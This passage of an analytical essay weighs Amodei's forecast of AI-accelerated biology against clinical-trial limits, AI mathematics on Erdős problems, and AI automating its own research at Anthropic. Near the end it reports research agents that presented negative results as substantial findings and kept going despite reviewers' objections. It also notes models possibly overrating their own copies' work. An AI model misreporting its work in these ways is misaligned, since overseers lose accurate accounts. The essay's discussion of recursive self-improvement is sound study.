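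Her best example is osteoporosis. Rats without ovaries lose bone much as women do after the menopause, and tests on them predict the effects of drugs so well that 83.7% of phase III osteoporosis trials succeed, compared with an average of 57.8% for all diseases. Yet only two candidate drugs remain in late-stage development. Fractures are rare and unpredictable, so a phase III trial typically follows 10,000 to 16,000 people for three to five years and costs between $500 million and $1 billion.

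However, the lecanemab calculation shows that success and speed are connected, because a stronger drug can be tested in fewer patients. The same is true of drugs that prevent fractures. Suppose 2% of untreated women break a bone each year. A trial needs about 65 fractures to detect a drug that halves this rate, so it must follow roughly 4,400 women for a year. If the drug prevented every fracture, about 800 women would be enough. In practice, a new osteoporosis drug must improve on existing ones that already prevent many fractures, which leaves less room for a large effect.

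In a reply to Teslo's article on Asimov Press, a reader imagined a miracle drug for a chronic disease. If every patient were perfectly healthy a few months after taking it, the reader argued, nobody would need a 15-year cycle of studies. This seems right for establishing whether the drug works, at least in people who are already ill.

A prevention trial can't measure recovery, because its participants are still healthy. In Alzheimer's, amyloid starts to build up more than a decade before symptoms. Amodei predicts that medicine will prevent the disease, but thinks existing damage may be very hard to reverse. If a drug must act in the first decade of that buildup, a trial has to wait for untreated people to fall ill, however well the drug works. Enrolling more people would shorten the wait only if the drug could also protect people about to develop symptoms.

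### Rare harms

The miracle drug could also harm people in ways a small trial would miss. If it kills one patient in 1,000, the chance that it kills none of n patients is 0.999ⁿ, which falls to 5% when n is about 3,000. So researchers need about 3,000 treated patients with no such deaths before they can be 95% confident that the true rate is below one in 1,000. This number doesn't depend on how well the drug works. A trial with 25 treated patients may be enough to prove that a strong drug is effective, but if none of them dies, researchers can be 95% confident only that the true death rate is below about 11%.

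A harm that resembles an ordinary illness is even harder to detect. If 1% of untreated people have a heart attack during a trial and the drug raises that to 1.2%, researchers need about 43,000 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the increase.

Clozapine, an unusually effective drug for schizophrenia, shows the difficulty. Dattani and Trefethen recount its history in a 2025 podcast episode, *Artificial intelligence is transforming how we discover and develop new medicines*. Chemists developed the drug in 1958, and several European countries approved it soon afterwards. Clusters of patients then developed a sometimes fatal loss of white blood cells, and many of the countries withdrew it. The FDA approved it only in 1990, with a system of regular blood tests to catch the problem early.

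People dying of cancer may reasonably accept a drug with little safety testing, but healthy people have more to lose. Jacob Trefethen, who funds medical research at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, asks whether he would advise an older relative to take a daily pill against Alzheimer's before anyone had taken it for five years. He struggles to see how AI could remove the need for several years of safety data on preventive drugs. Someone he respects told him he was far too cautious, and he says he isn't sure.

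Saloni Dattani suggests that AI might learn to predict a drug's harms from its structure or from a simulated liver. To show that such predictions could replace a trial, researchers would have to check them against many drugs whose harms they already knew. Companies keep much of the data on failed drugs private, so governments could help by requiring them to publish it.

### The COVID vaccines

Amodei's example of a fast approval is the mRNA vaccines for COVID-19, which took nine months. Moderna gave its vaccine to the first volunteer in March 2020, and in December the FDA granted emergency authorisation to it and a similar one from Pfizer and BioNTech. The FDA did not fully approve the Pfizer vaccine until August 2021.

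Part of the speed came from earlier work. Researchers had studied related coronaviruses for years and knew which protein to target and how to hold it in the right shape. They had also spent decades learning to make mRNA safe to inject. Governments saved time by paying for factories before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked. Companies overlapped the trial phases instead of finishing one before planning the next, and the FDA took only three weeks to decide on Pfizer's application.

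Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine trial could finish quickly because the virus was spreading so widely. The vaccine prevented 95% of cases, but the trial still needed about 43,000 volunteers because fewer than 1% of those on placebo caught COVID-19 in the time available. There were 162 cases in the placebo group and eight in the vaccine group. Had infections been ten times rarer, the trial would have needed ten times as many volunteers or several more years. It also helped that an infection appears within days, whereas a return of cancer can take years.

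Amodei thinks regulators should have approved the COVID vaccines in about two months. That would probably have required challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately expose volunteers to the virus. In *My vaccine crackpottery*, Aaronson argued for these trials and for starting mass production months earlier. Complex Systems' *The future of pandemic preparedness, with Joshua Morrison* notes that researchers in England ran COVID challenge studies in 2021, after the vaccines were in use. In the first study, about half of the unvaccinated volunteers became infected. At that rate, researchers testing a vaccine as good as Pfizer's on 20 vaccinated and 20 unvaccinated volunteers could have expected about one infection in the vaccinated group and ten in the unvaccinated group, and they would have had the result within weeks.

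Researchers would have learned little from such a small trial about old or sick people, whom they could not ethically infect, and nothing about rare harms. Even the large trials missed some rare harms. Johnson & Johnson tested its vaccine on about 20,000 people, but doctors established that it could cause dangerous blood clots, in a few people per million, only after millions had received it.

The COVID vaccines are therefore good evidence that a year is enough for a vaccine against a common, fast-acting infection. This supports Amodei's prediction about infectious disease much more than his predictions about dementia or lifespan.

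### Faster trials without better drugs

Another trial from the same pandemic suggests that weak drugs are not the main reason for delay. RECOVERY, a trial in British hospitals, took about 100 days in 2020 to show that the steroid dexamethasone saved the lives of people with severe COVID-19. Of the patients who took it, 22.9% died within 28 days, compared with 25.7% of those who didn't. The effect was so modest that detecting it required more than 6,000 patients. But nearly every large hospital in the country took part, the paperwork for each patient was short, and each patient had to be followed for only four weeks.

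Reformers would like more trials to work this way. Teslo proposes that the United States copy Australia, where an ethics committee reviews most early trials and researchers notify the regulator before they begin. In informal interviews, industry leaders told her that Australian sites can start giving patients a drug about twice as fast as American ones. Australia also lets small trials follow more flexible manufacturing standards. American researchers often have to meet those for mass-produced drugs, which can cost millions of dollars even for a trial with a handful of patients.

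Amodei also wants reform, but he emphasizes approval. In the interview with Patel, he worried that AI would discover drugs so quickly that "the pipeline will get jammed up". He suggested that regulators could drop some requirements designed for drugs that barely work. The article on cancer in Transformer, a publication about AI, contrasts Amodei's wish for trials to demand less with Teslo's wish for more and faster early trials. The two reforms are compatible, but hers would presumably matter more while AI's predictions about people are still poor, since early trials produce the data needed to improve them.

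Running many more trials at once also takes more patients. Doctors diagnose about two million cancers a year in the United States, and roughly 7% of patients, about 140,000 people, join a treatment trial. If AI produced a thousand promising cancer drugs a year, testing them would take 500,000 patients at 500 per drug, or 50,000 at 50 per drug. Amodei's plan for massive parallelism therefore depends on his assumption that the drugs will be very good, since more effective drugs can be tested on fewer patients. Rare diseases would remain a problem, because a disease with 300 known patients can't support ten trials at once.

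A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *The costs of caution* offers a more general reply. Suppose human scientists would cure cancer in 2200, and AI as capable as people arrives in 2035. Even if human trials then take several years, the cure might come in 2040, 160 years earlier. The commenter also thinks AI might find such reliable ways to verify drugs that people would buy them without trials wherever the law allowed. The cancer example is a good answer to anyone who thinks trials make AI unimportant for medicine, but it doesn't support a forecast of five years, since the cure takes that whole period to arrive.

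### Quick measurements in place of slow outcomes

Everyone in this debate wants better surrogate endpoints, which are quick measurements, such as tumour size or bone density, that stand in for what patients care about. The reason, according to the *Transformer* article, is that researchers have to wait five years to learn whether a cancer treatment keeps people in remission that long, and improving the drug doesn't shorten the wait.

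Surrogates also influence which drugs companies develop. Teslo cites a 2015 study of cancer research, which found that the FDA relied on surrogates in about 92% of approvals for blood cancers but only about half of those for solid tumours. Blood cancers attracted 112% more private investment. The study estimated that each year saved in bringing a treatment to market raises investment by 7% to 23%.

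A surrogate can mislead, though, because a drug may change the measurement without changing the disease. In a trial reported in 1990, fluoride raised the bone density of women with osteoporosis by 35% in the lower spine over four years. Denser bones normally break less often, but fluoride also made the bone weaker. The women taking it had about as many new spinal fractures as those on placebo and about three times as many fractures elsewhere.

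To check a surrogate, researchers look across many drugs to see whether a drug's effect on the surrogate predicts its effect on the real outcome. Each data point comes from a completed trial that measured the slow outcome. According to Teslo, the effort to have the FDA accept bone density for osteoporosis trials took 12 years, mainly because different companies held the data, few funders would pay for the work, and the approval process was long and opaque. AI could analyse the data much faster, but only after someone has collected them.

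University of Cambridge's *AI can accelerate search for more effective Alzheimer’s medicines by streamlining clinical trials* describes a model that predicts how quickly people with early memory problems will develop Alzheimer's. The researchers used it to re-examine a drug trial that had failed overall. The drug had cleared amyloid both in patients predicted to decline slowly and in those predicted to decline fast, but it slowed the loss of mental ability only in the first group, by 46%, so removing amyloid was not enough on its own. Using the model to choose suitable patients could make future trials smaller, but a new trial should first confirm the result, because researchers who divide up old data often find differences by chance.

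### Testing a drug against ageing

Surrogates matter most for ageing, because its outcome takes the longest to observe. Amodei guesses that researchers most need reliable markers of human ageing that are not "Goodhart-able". The term refers to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measurement often stops being a good guide once people try to improve it. Researchers can already estimate a person's age from chemical marks on DNA, but a drug might change the marks without affecting ageing.

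Checking such a marker against deaths would be slow, because a drug that slows ageing lowers the risk of dying only gradually. At 70, people have roughly a 2% chance of dying within a year, and the risk doubles about every eight years. Suppose a drug halves the pace of ageing from then on, so that the risk doubles every 16 years. After one year, treated people would be only about 4% less likely to die than untreated people of the same age, and after ten years about 35% less likely. The table gives the approximate number of people a trial would need for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

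| Length of trial | Total number of people |
|---|---|
| 1 year | 3.3 million |
| 5 years | 22,000 |
| 10 years | 2,400 |

A rich country could organise the five-year trial, and the trial might show that a change in the marker after six months predicts who survives. If so, researchers could test further drugs of the same kind in months. This fits within Amodei's ten-year timeline, but the first trial alone would take up all of his five-year one, and the marker would still need checking for drugs that work differently. Blood samples from old trials could speed up the search for a marker, because researchers could test hundreds of candidates on them at once, but no past trial included a drug that greatly slowed human ageing.

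Amodei has some grounds for thinking such drugs are possible, noting that existing drugs lengthen the maximum lifespan of rats by 25% to 50% and that some turtles live for 200 years. But lower death rates at 75 would not prove that people could live to 150. If a drug halved the risk of death at every age and the risk kept doubling every eight years, people would gain only about eight years of life. Gaining 75 years in this way would require cutting the risk more than 600-fold. A drug that slows ageing itself could do more, but nobody would know for decades whether it kept working in people aged 110 or 130. For this reason, Amodei concedes in a footnote that the proof may come after the window closes.

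### How AI-designed drugs have done so far

Today's AI is far less capable than the system Amodei describes, but its drugs give an early indication of which stages become faster. The label "AI-designed" is loose, since nearly every company now uses some machine learning. These are some of the best-known cases:

| Drug and disease | What AI or computation did | Furthest result |
|---|---|---|
| Zasocitinib, for psoriasis | helped chemists at Nimbus and Schrödinger choose the molecule | two successful phase III trials, which Takeda reported in December 2025 |
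| Rentosertib, for lung scarring | chose the target and designed the molecule, at Insilico Medicine | a promising phase II trial, published in June 2025 |
| REC-994, for a blood-vessel disorder of the brain | found a new use for a known molecule, at Recursion | phase II showed no lasting benefit, and Recursion dropped it in 2025 |
| BEN-2293, for eczema | chose the target, at BenevolentAI | failed in phase II in 2023 |

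Rentosertib is the closest to Amodei's idea, because AI had a large role in both the biology and the chemistry. Insilico says it needed less than 30 months to get from choosing a target to the first trial in people, which is quick. In the phase II trial, 71 patients took the drug or a placebo for 12 weeks. Patients on the highest dose could breathe out an average of 98 millilitres more than before, while those on placebo could breathe out 20 less. Only 18 patients took that dose, so a larger trial might find a smaller effect or none. By the time Insilico published the result, human testing had lasted longer than the discovery stage.

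*How Successful Are AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials?* (Jayatunga et al., 2024) counted results across companies. Of 24 AI-discovered drugs, 21 had succeeded in phase I, well above the usual rate, but only four of ten had succeeded in phase II. With so few drugs, the true phase II rate could be anywhere from about 12% to 74%, so the study can't show whether AI-discovered drugs are more likely than others to work in patients. If both rates held and later-stage success rates didn't change, about 18% of AI-discovered drugs would reach the market, roughly twice the normal share. That would be valuable, but each drug would take as long as before to get there.

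*Transformer* reported in 2026 that no drug labelled "AI-discovered" had reached the market. It also criticised people who credited AI with a cancer vaccine from Moderna. Machine learning had contributed, but the vaccine had entered human trials before ChatGPT appeared. Amodei wrote that the most accurate criticism of AI companies, including his own, was that they hadn't yet delivered on their big promises to benefit the world. David Ricks, the head of the drug company Eli Lilly, said in Fortune (2026) that general AI models are "not particularly good" at biology and chemistry questions because they are trained on human language.

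AI has had one quick success with an existing drug. In February 2020, researchers at BenevolentAI used the company's software to suggest that baricitinib, an arthritis pill, might help people with COVID-19. The FDA authorised it for emergency use that November and fully approved it in 2022, after trials showed that it reduced deaths. Testing was easier than it would be for a new drug against a slow disease, because doctors already knew the pill's main side effects and patients' outcomes were clear within weeks.

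### Getting approved treatments to patients

Amodei thinks medical inventions have been put to use more reliably than most technologies, because doctors generally prescribe drugs once regulators approve them. He worries more about people in places like rural Mississippi and about poor countries, where, he told Patel, markets often don't function.

Trefethen sees more obstacles. He set out his views in a series of blog posts in 2025, starting with *What does AI progress mean for medical progress?*, and he and Dattani go through the stages of drug development in their podcast. Besides trials, they discuss poor animal models, manufacturing, delivery, weak financial incentives and public trust. He expects few problems with manufacturing simple pills, because they cost pennies to make. Treatments such as CAR-T are much harder to make, because technicians have to engineer each patient's own cells.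 Some therapies also need expensive scans or trained staff to monitor the patient.

Trefethen's example is malaria. Antibodies could protect West African children through the rainy season, but after 50 years of manufacturing improvements, they still cost more than $10 a gram to make, which he says is too expensive for public health budgets. He thinks lowering the price would take large investments and many years of small improvements on the production line. Neither he nor Dattani expects AI to cure all diseases within a decade, though he is more optimistic than she is that progress could come in sudden jumps.

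## Research that needs only computers: mathematics and AI development

Mathematicians don't have to wait for mice to age or for patients to join a trial. If such waiting is what mainly holds biology back, AI should speed up mathematics much more than biology. It should also speed up AI development, where experiments consist of training or testing models on computers. Both fields produced plenty of evidence in 2026, though none of it came from a system that clearly met Amodei's definition of powerful AI.

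### Paul Erdős's open problems

A website by Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, lists 1,217 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, who died in 1996. In August 2026, 652 were still open. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) uses 68 of these as a test for AI systems. Bloom picked problems that he thought were difficult and interesting, and that would deserve a paper in a high-level journal if a person solved them.

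Each system gets one attempt at each problem, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. It has no internet access, but it can search an offline collection of 476,000 mathematics papers. It must write its proof or disproof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. A separate program then confirms that the submission proves exactly the stated claim and adds no assumptions.

Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems in the first runs, while four other leading models solved none. Epoch then gave Astra bigger budgets and more attempts. Astra solved five problems, succeeding in all ten attempts at two of them and in four of ten attempts at the other three. All 172 attempts at the remaining problems failed. The whole effort cost over $220,000.

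By 29 October, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) listed 17 of the 68 problems as solved, many of them by an OpenAI release earlier that month. Mathematicians, with some help from AI near the end, took decades to resolve the 565 problems on Bloom's list that were no longer open in August. If the average problem had been around for 50 years, they resolved a little over 1% of the open problems each year. At that rate they would have solved fewer than one of these 68 in a year, so solving 17 in under three months is at least fifty times faster.

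That is far beyond the tenfold acceleration Amodei predicts for biology, but the pace may not last. A new model can try every open problem on a list within days and solve the ones it can, and the other 51 may then stay unsolved until there is a better model. Mathematicians also decide which new questions to ask and build theories to address them, and a list of Erdős problems doesn't measure that work.

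### Who has checked the proofs

The mathematical results OpenAI published in October came from an unreleased model. DeBardeleben reports that the company gave the model about 4,000 open problems and published 722 manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of results. An average result took the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. Even if all 4,000 problems had taken that long, 500 copies of the model could have worked through them in a day.

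People can't check the results nearly as fast. If an expert needed two weeks for each manuscript, the whole release would take about 30 working years. How much checking each of the year's main results has had varies a good deal:

| AI result in 2026 | Formal check | Review by mathematicians |
|---|---|---|
| Unit-distance problem, May | Lean version made afterwards | nine experts wrote a companion paper |
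| Ten results from OpenAI, August | Lean proofs | no peer review at the time of the announcement |
| Five Erdős problems in Epoch's runs, September | Lean proofs | experts had yet to study the solutions |
| 722 manuscripts, October | Lean proofs for many | still to come for most; OpenAI warns that the unformalised results may contain errors |

The unit-distance problem concerns how many pairs among *n* points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. An OpenAI model disproved Erdős's conjecture about it. OpenAI sent the proof privately to independent mathematicians, according to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*. Nine of them, including Bloom and Tim Gowers, signed a paper about the proof, and Gowers called the result "a milestone in AI mathematics".

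OpenAI supplied Lean proofs for the August results, which it presented in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. These proofs leave very little doubt that an argument is valid, but SiliconANGLE (2026) points out that a mathematician still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem and judge whether the result matters. In Epoch's test, AI translated 18 of the 68 statements into Lean, and Bloom reviewed the translations.

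Formal proofs can also be very long. The unit-distance proof filled 18 pages in ordinary mathematical language and 1.2 million lines in Lean. Epoch AI attributes most of the difference to a deep theorem that was missing from Lean's library. Once such a theorem is added, later proofs can reuse it, so formal proofs should get shorter as the library grows.

Proofs without a Lean version are riskier to build on. OpenAI published its attempts at ten research-level problems in *Our First Proof submissions* (February 2026) and acknowledged that correctness was hard to establish without expert review. If a proof relies on ten unchecked results, each with an independent 95% chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is only about 60%.

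Some results take little work to check. In the degree–diameter problem, mathematicians look for the largest network in which no point has more than a set number of links and any point can reach any other within a set number of steps. A computer can test a proposed network directly. DeBardeleben counts 192 new records in roughly the first nine months of 2026, in 80 of the 126 cases in the standard table. He cautions that older records are incomplete and that the timing doesn't prove AI was responsible.

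Checking therefore now limits how fast mathematicians can absorb what AI produces. It limits the AI much less, because a model can build on a theorem that Lean has verified even if no person has understood it. More computing power also produces more formal proofs, whereas a biologist cannot test a drug with computing power alone.

### Thirty thousand agents

Anthropic published figures in September 2026 on how much of its own research and development Claude does. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that about 30,000 AI agents were working at any one time in August on the company's most-used internal platform. Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February.

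Those ratings use Epoch AI's scale, which runs from 0 (no AI involvement) to 5 (no human involvement). At level 3, AI "collaborates" by doing large parts of a task under close human direction. At level 4, it "leads" by completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, but none was at level 5, where AI would find the problem, solve it and deploy the solution on its own.

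These percentages don't show how much faster the work goes. By Amdahl's law, if the 26% that Claude leads took no time and the rest took as long as before, the work as a whole would go only 1.35 times faster. If the 64% or so on which Claude collaborates also went twice as fast, the whole would go about 2.4 times faster.

The ratings also come from Anthropic itself. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic used Slack messages and other internal records, and Anthropic acknowledges that its own models did the rating. A model may overrate work by another copy of itself because it tends to miss the same mistakes. The rise since February is more informative than the level, provided the method and the rating model stayed the same.

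An Anthropic study from October helps explain why 30,000 agents don't add as much as 30,000 researchers would. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that agents spend about 80% of their session time waiting for a person to respond. Setting up and supervising agents accounted for 10% of interactive sessions in autumn 2025 and 22% the following spring.

By August, employees were directing agents that worked six times as many hours as the employees did. But *Anthropic сократила джуниор-специалистов среди технических сотрудников с 27% до 9%* (2026), a Russian report on the same study, notes that the agents' hours count computing and tool use rather than useful work. In some teams, reading everything the agents produced could take more than half the working week.

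Writing more code likewise leaves more code for people to review. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, human review became the constraint at Anthropic, which the company described as a case of Amdahl's law. A company will also tend to give its first thousand agents more valuable work than its last thousand, so the gain from each extra agent should fall even if nobody had to review its output.

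### How much faster AI development has become

In its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, also from September, Anthropic reported no sustained doubling of its pace of progress that it could attribute to AI. This is consistent with the automation figures, because AI can lead a quarter of the work without doubling the pace of overall progress.

Anthropic has looked for acceleration in the slope of a capability index, a single score that combines many benchmarks. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on the method, explains that the slope reflects the work that went into building a model, so it can't show what that model will contribute to the next one. The slope had already steepened when Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview earlier in 2026, but the company attributed the change to advances by human researchers.

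METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, later studied Anthropic. Between 12 August and 29 October, it had access to internal data on training and computing power, scores for unreleased models, and interviews with staff. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* reports METR's conclusion that by October the company was progressing about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The plausible range was 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace. METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI in research, and thought growth in computing power did not explain it.

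The two findings are closer than they look. If progress doubled and AI accounted for 80% of the extra speed, AI alone would have made progress about 1.8 times as fast, just short of a doubling. METR's study also covered several more weeks of work than the system card could have.

METR cautioned that its figure could exaggerate how much the models had improved, because its index measured tasks that are easy to verify, and that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. Before the report came out, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* had warned in January that what outsiders know about automated AI research depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases" from companies.

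Some employees gave much higher estimates, saying in informal Slack polls that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* points out that people are bad at estimating their own speedup. Even an accurate estimate would describe only their own work, which is one input to progress.

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* discusses how the two are related. Anthropic had estimated that doubling overall progress would take an uplift roughly ten times larger than it observed, or about 40-fold. The essay's author thinks researchers would have to work only about five times faster, and understands a model by the AI Futures Project to put the figure at around eight. If progress rises as a fixed power of the speed of people's work, those estimates imply the following:

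| Speed-up of people's work needed to double progress | Progress if people work 4× faster | Progress if people work 12× faster |
|---|---|---|
| 5× (Redwood Research) | 1.8× | 2.9× |
| 8× (AI Futures Project) | 1.6× | 2.3× |
| 40× (Anthropic) | 1.3× | 1.6× |

METR estimates that AI has nearly doubled the speed of progress, which fits several combinations in the table. That speedup could mean that people work about four times faster and Redwood's estimate is right, or that they work much faster and something else holds progress back.

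### Chips as the laboratory

The most obvious possible limit on AI research is computing power. Researchers have to train models to find out whether an idea works, so they need computing power much as biologists need incubators. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Tom Cunningham of METR and colleagues, cites an estimate that OpenAI used only about 10% of its research computing in 2024 to train the final versions of its models. Most of the rest went to experiments.

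Nobody knows how well extra thinking can replace these experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite one attempt to estimate the elasticity of substitution between labour and experimental computing, which they report was inconclusive. In it, Whitfill and Wu used changes in the relative prices of researchers and chips, but the data were too weak to show whether the elasticity is low.

Researchers can save computing power by testing ideas on small models, but the results may not carry over to large ones. Cunningham and colleagues cite research by Gundlach and others, which found that better algorithms cut the computing needed for initial training by a factor of 2.5 a year at the largest scale, compared with 1.5 for small models. Some improvements therefore seem to have their full effect only in large, expensive training runs.

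With more chips, AI developers can run more experiments at once and often finish each one sooner, whereas biologists can't make cells divide faster by adding incubators. The total supply of AI chips has been growing about 3.3-fold a year, which would bring a 400-fold increase in five years if it continued. But if the computing needed to train the largest models grows just as quickly, developers won't be able to run any more full-scale experiments than they can now.

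AI agents and experiments also compete for the same chips, though the agents seem to use few of them at present. If Anthropic's 30,000 agents each wrote 50 tokens per second without pausing, they would produce 1.5 million tokens per second in total, less than 1% of what Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's hardware could produce in 2025. A leading company could presumably run many more agents, so it is more likely to be short of people to direct them, experiments for them to run or tasks they can do well.

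### Agents with an open question

OpenAI announced in September that it had built an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company hopes to have an automated researcher by March 2028. Much of the difference is that the researcher would decide for itself what to try and when to give up.

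Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested this with two papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made public. They gave an agent using Claude Opus 4.8 each paper's central question, six days, $3,000 for running the model, more computing for experiments and full internet access. The original authors then reviewed the agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

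The agents did all the engineering without help, but the researchers rejected both papers, giving them scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. Both agents had proposed ideas much like the researchers' own. The agents tested these ideas on small or artificial datasets, got negative results and presented them as substantial findings. Within ten hours they had given up their most ambitious goals, and they finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

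The agents also asked other AI systems to review their drafts. These AI reviewers raised many of the problems that the human reviewers later found, and never recommended acceptance in dozens of rounds. In response, the agents added caveats and continued with the same approach. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software failed in nearly all the same ways.

More copies or a larger budget would probably not have saved these projects, since the agents didn't use what they had. But two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers, who had already answered the questions in their own way, knew that AI had written the submissions. The study also predates Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. AI systems have improved quickly at easier parts of research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that in 2024 AI systems could reproduce the results of about 20% of the papers in one benchmark,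 and that fifteen months later they had effectively mastered the benchmark.

### When an improvement pays for the next one

A better model can help researchers build a still better one, but that doesn't guarantee that progress keeps accelerating. The paper by Cunningham and colleagues works out when it would. The idea is to follow one improvement around a loop: better algorithms make AI more capable, more capable AI adds to research effort, and more research effort produces better algorithms. The strength of the loop is the product of three elasticities, each of which gives the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%:

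strength = (algorithms from research) × (research effort from capability) × (capability from algorithms)

If the strength of the feedback is above 1, progress accelerates even with no additional people or chips. If it is 0.6, an improvement of one unit leads to another of 0.6, then 0.36, and so on, for a total of 2.5 units. In that case, the feedback multiplies the benefit of human research and new chips, but progress still depends on them.

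Cunningham and colleagues calculate that the loop in which AI speeds up AI research would sustain itself if each extra point on Epoch AI's capability index raised research productivity by at least 15%. Reports from AI engineers suggest that each point has raised it by about 9% since coding agents appeared, roughly 60% of that threshold. This is a back-of-the-envelope estimate, and the figure seems to have been rising.

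The calculation covers only the kinds of ability that improve algorithms. AI might become far better at optimising programs, where a computer can check the answer, without improving nearly as much at biology. Even within AI development, a spurt could end when progress depends on work that AI doesn't help with, or when the algorithms approach their limits.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) also includes a delay between an improvement and the research gains it brings. If the strength were 1.2 and each round of the loop took six months, then after five years a round would bring about six times as much improvement as the first. That would be a very large acceleration, but far slower than the transformation within days that Amodei rejects.

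### Footnote 10 and its critics

In footnote 10 of his essay, Amodei plays down AI that builds better AI, on the grounds that intelligence has diminishing returns. The LessWrong commenter objected that AI could become far smarter, faster and more numerous within the 5 to 10 years, and that vastly more energy and better computers could make it possible to solve problems that nobody can compute today.

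The first part of this objection is hard to answer. AI doesn't need a self-sustaining loop to surpass top humans, because developers would have 5 to 10 years after powerful AI arrives to improve it with more chips and better algorithms. METR's study suggests the pace has already picked up. Results on the Erdős problems, like the earlier FrontierMath runs, also suggest that a better model can do what more attempts with an older one can't. The comparison between Astra and OpenAI's newer model isn't entirely fair, though, since Epoch required a Lean proof from every attempt.

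People might choose to stop, however. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, reports that in September 2026 Amodei called for regulation and a broader slowdown in AI development. An Anthropic employee in the LessWrong discussion thought that humanity probably wouldn't want everything to change as fast as it could, but still put the chance of technologies such as nanotechnology arriving within the essay's window at 30% to 40%.

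The claim in Amodei's footnote could still hold if AI keeps improving, as long as the extra ability makes little difference to biology. Mathematics can't test that, because mathematicians don't have to wait for slow experiments. In the earlier example of a project with eight dependent steps, even a biologist whose every attempt worked would need 16 months. Far greater intelligence could shorten that only by skipping steps, for instance by deducing a result that others would have to measure.

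Simulation is one possible way to skip experiments. A human cell contains roughly 10¹⁴ atoms, and a standard simulation advances them about a millionth of a billionth of a second per step. At 1,000 operations per atom per step, simulating a cell for one day would take around 10³⁷ operations. Ten million H100 chips, each performing 10¹⁵ operations per second, would need about 30 million years. To finish in a day, they would have to be ten billion times faster, and someone would still have to measure where the atoms were at the start. A much smarter system would look for a method that needs less computation because it leaves out most of the atoms, but it would need experiments to learn which details it could safely ignore.

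Amodei therefore has to assume that millions of minds at the level of the best humans would find most of the practical ways around biology's limits, and that smarter minds would find few more. This is awkward for him because his main forecast depends on intelligence getting around those limits. If geniuses can replace years of animal studies with a few weeks of work on cells, it isn't obvious why something much more intelligent couldn't replace the work on cells too.

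His critic has to assume more. AI would have to become much better at science in general, not just at tasks a computer can check. Much shorter routes to the same discoveries would also have to exist, and people would have to build what those routes require, such as nanotechnology or enormous new computers, early enough to use it within the 5 to 10 years.
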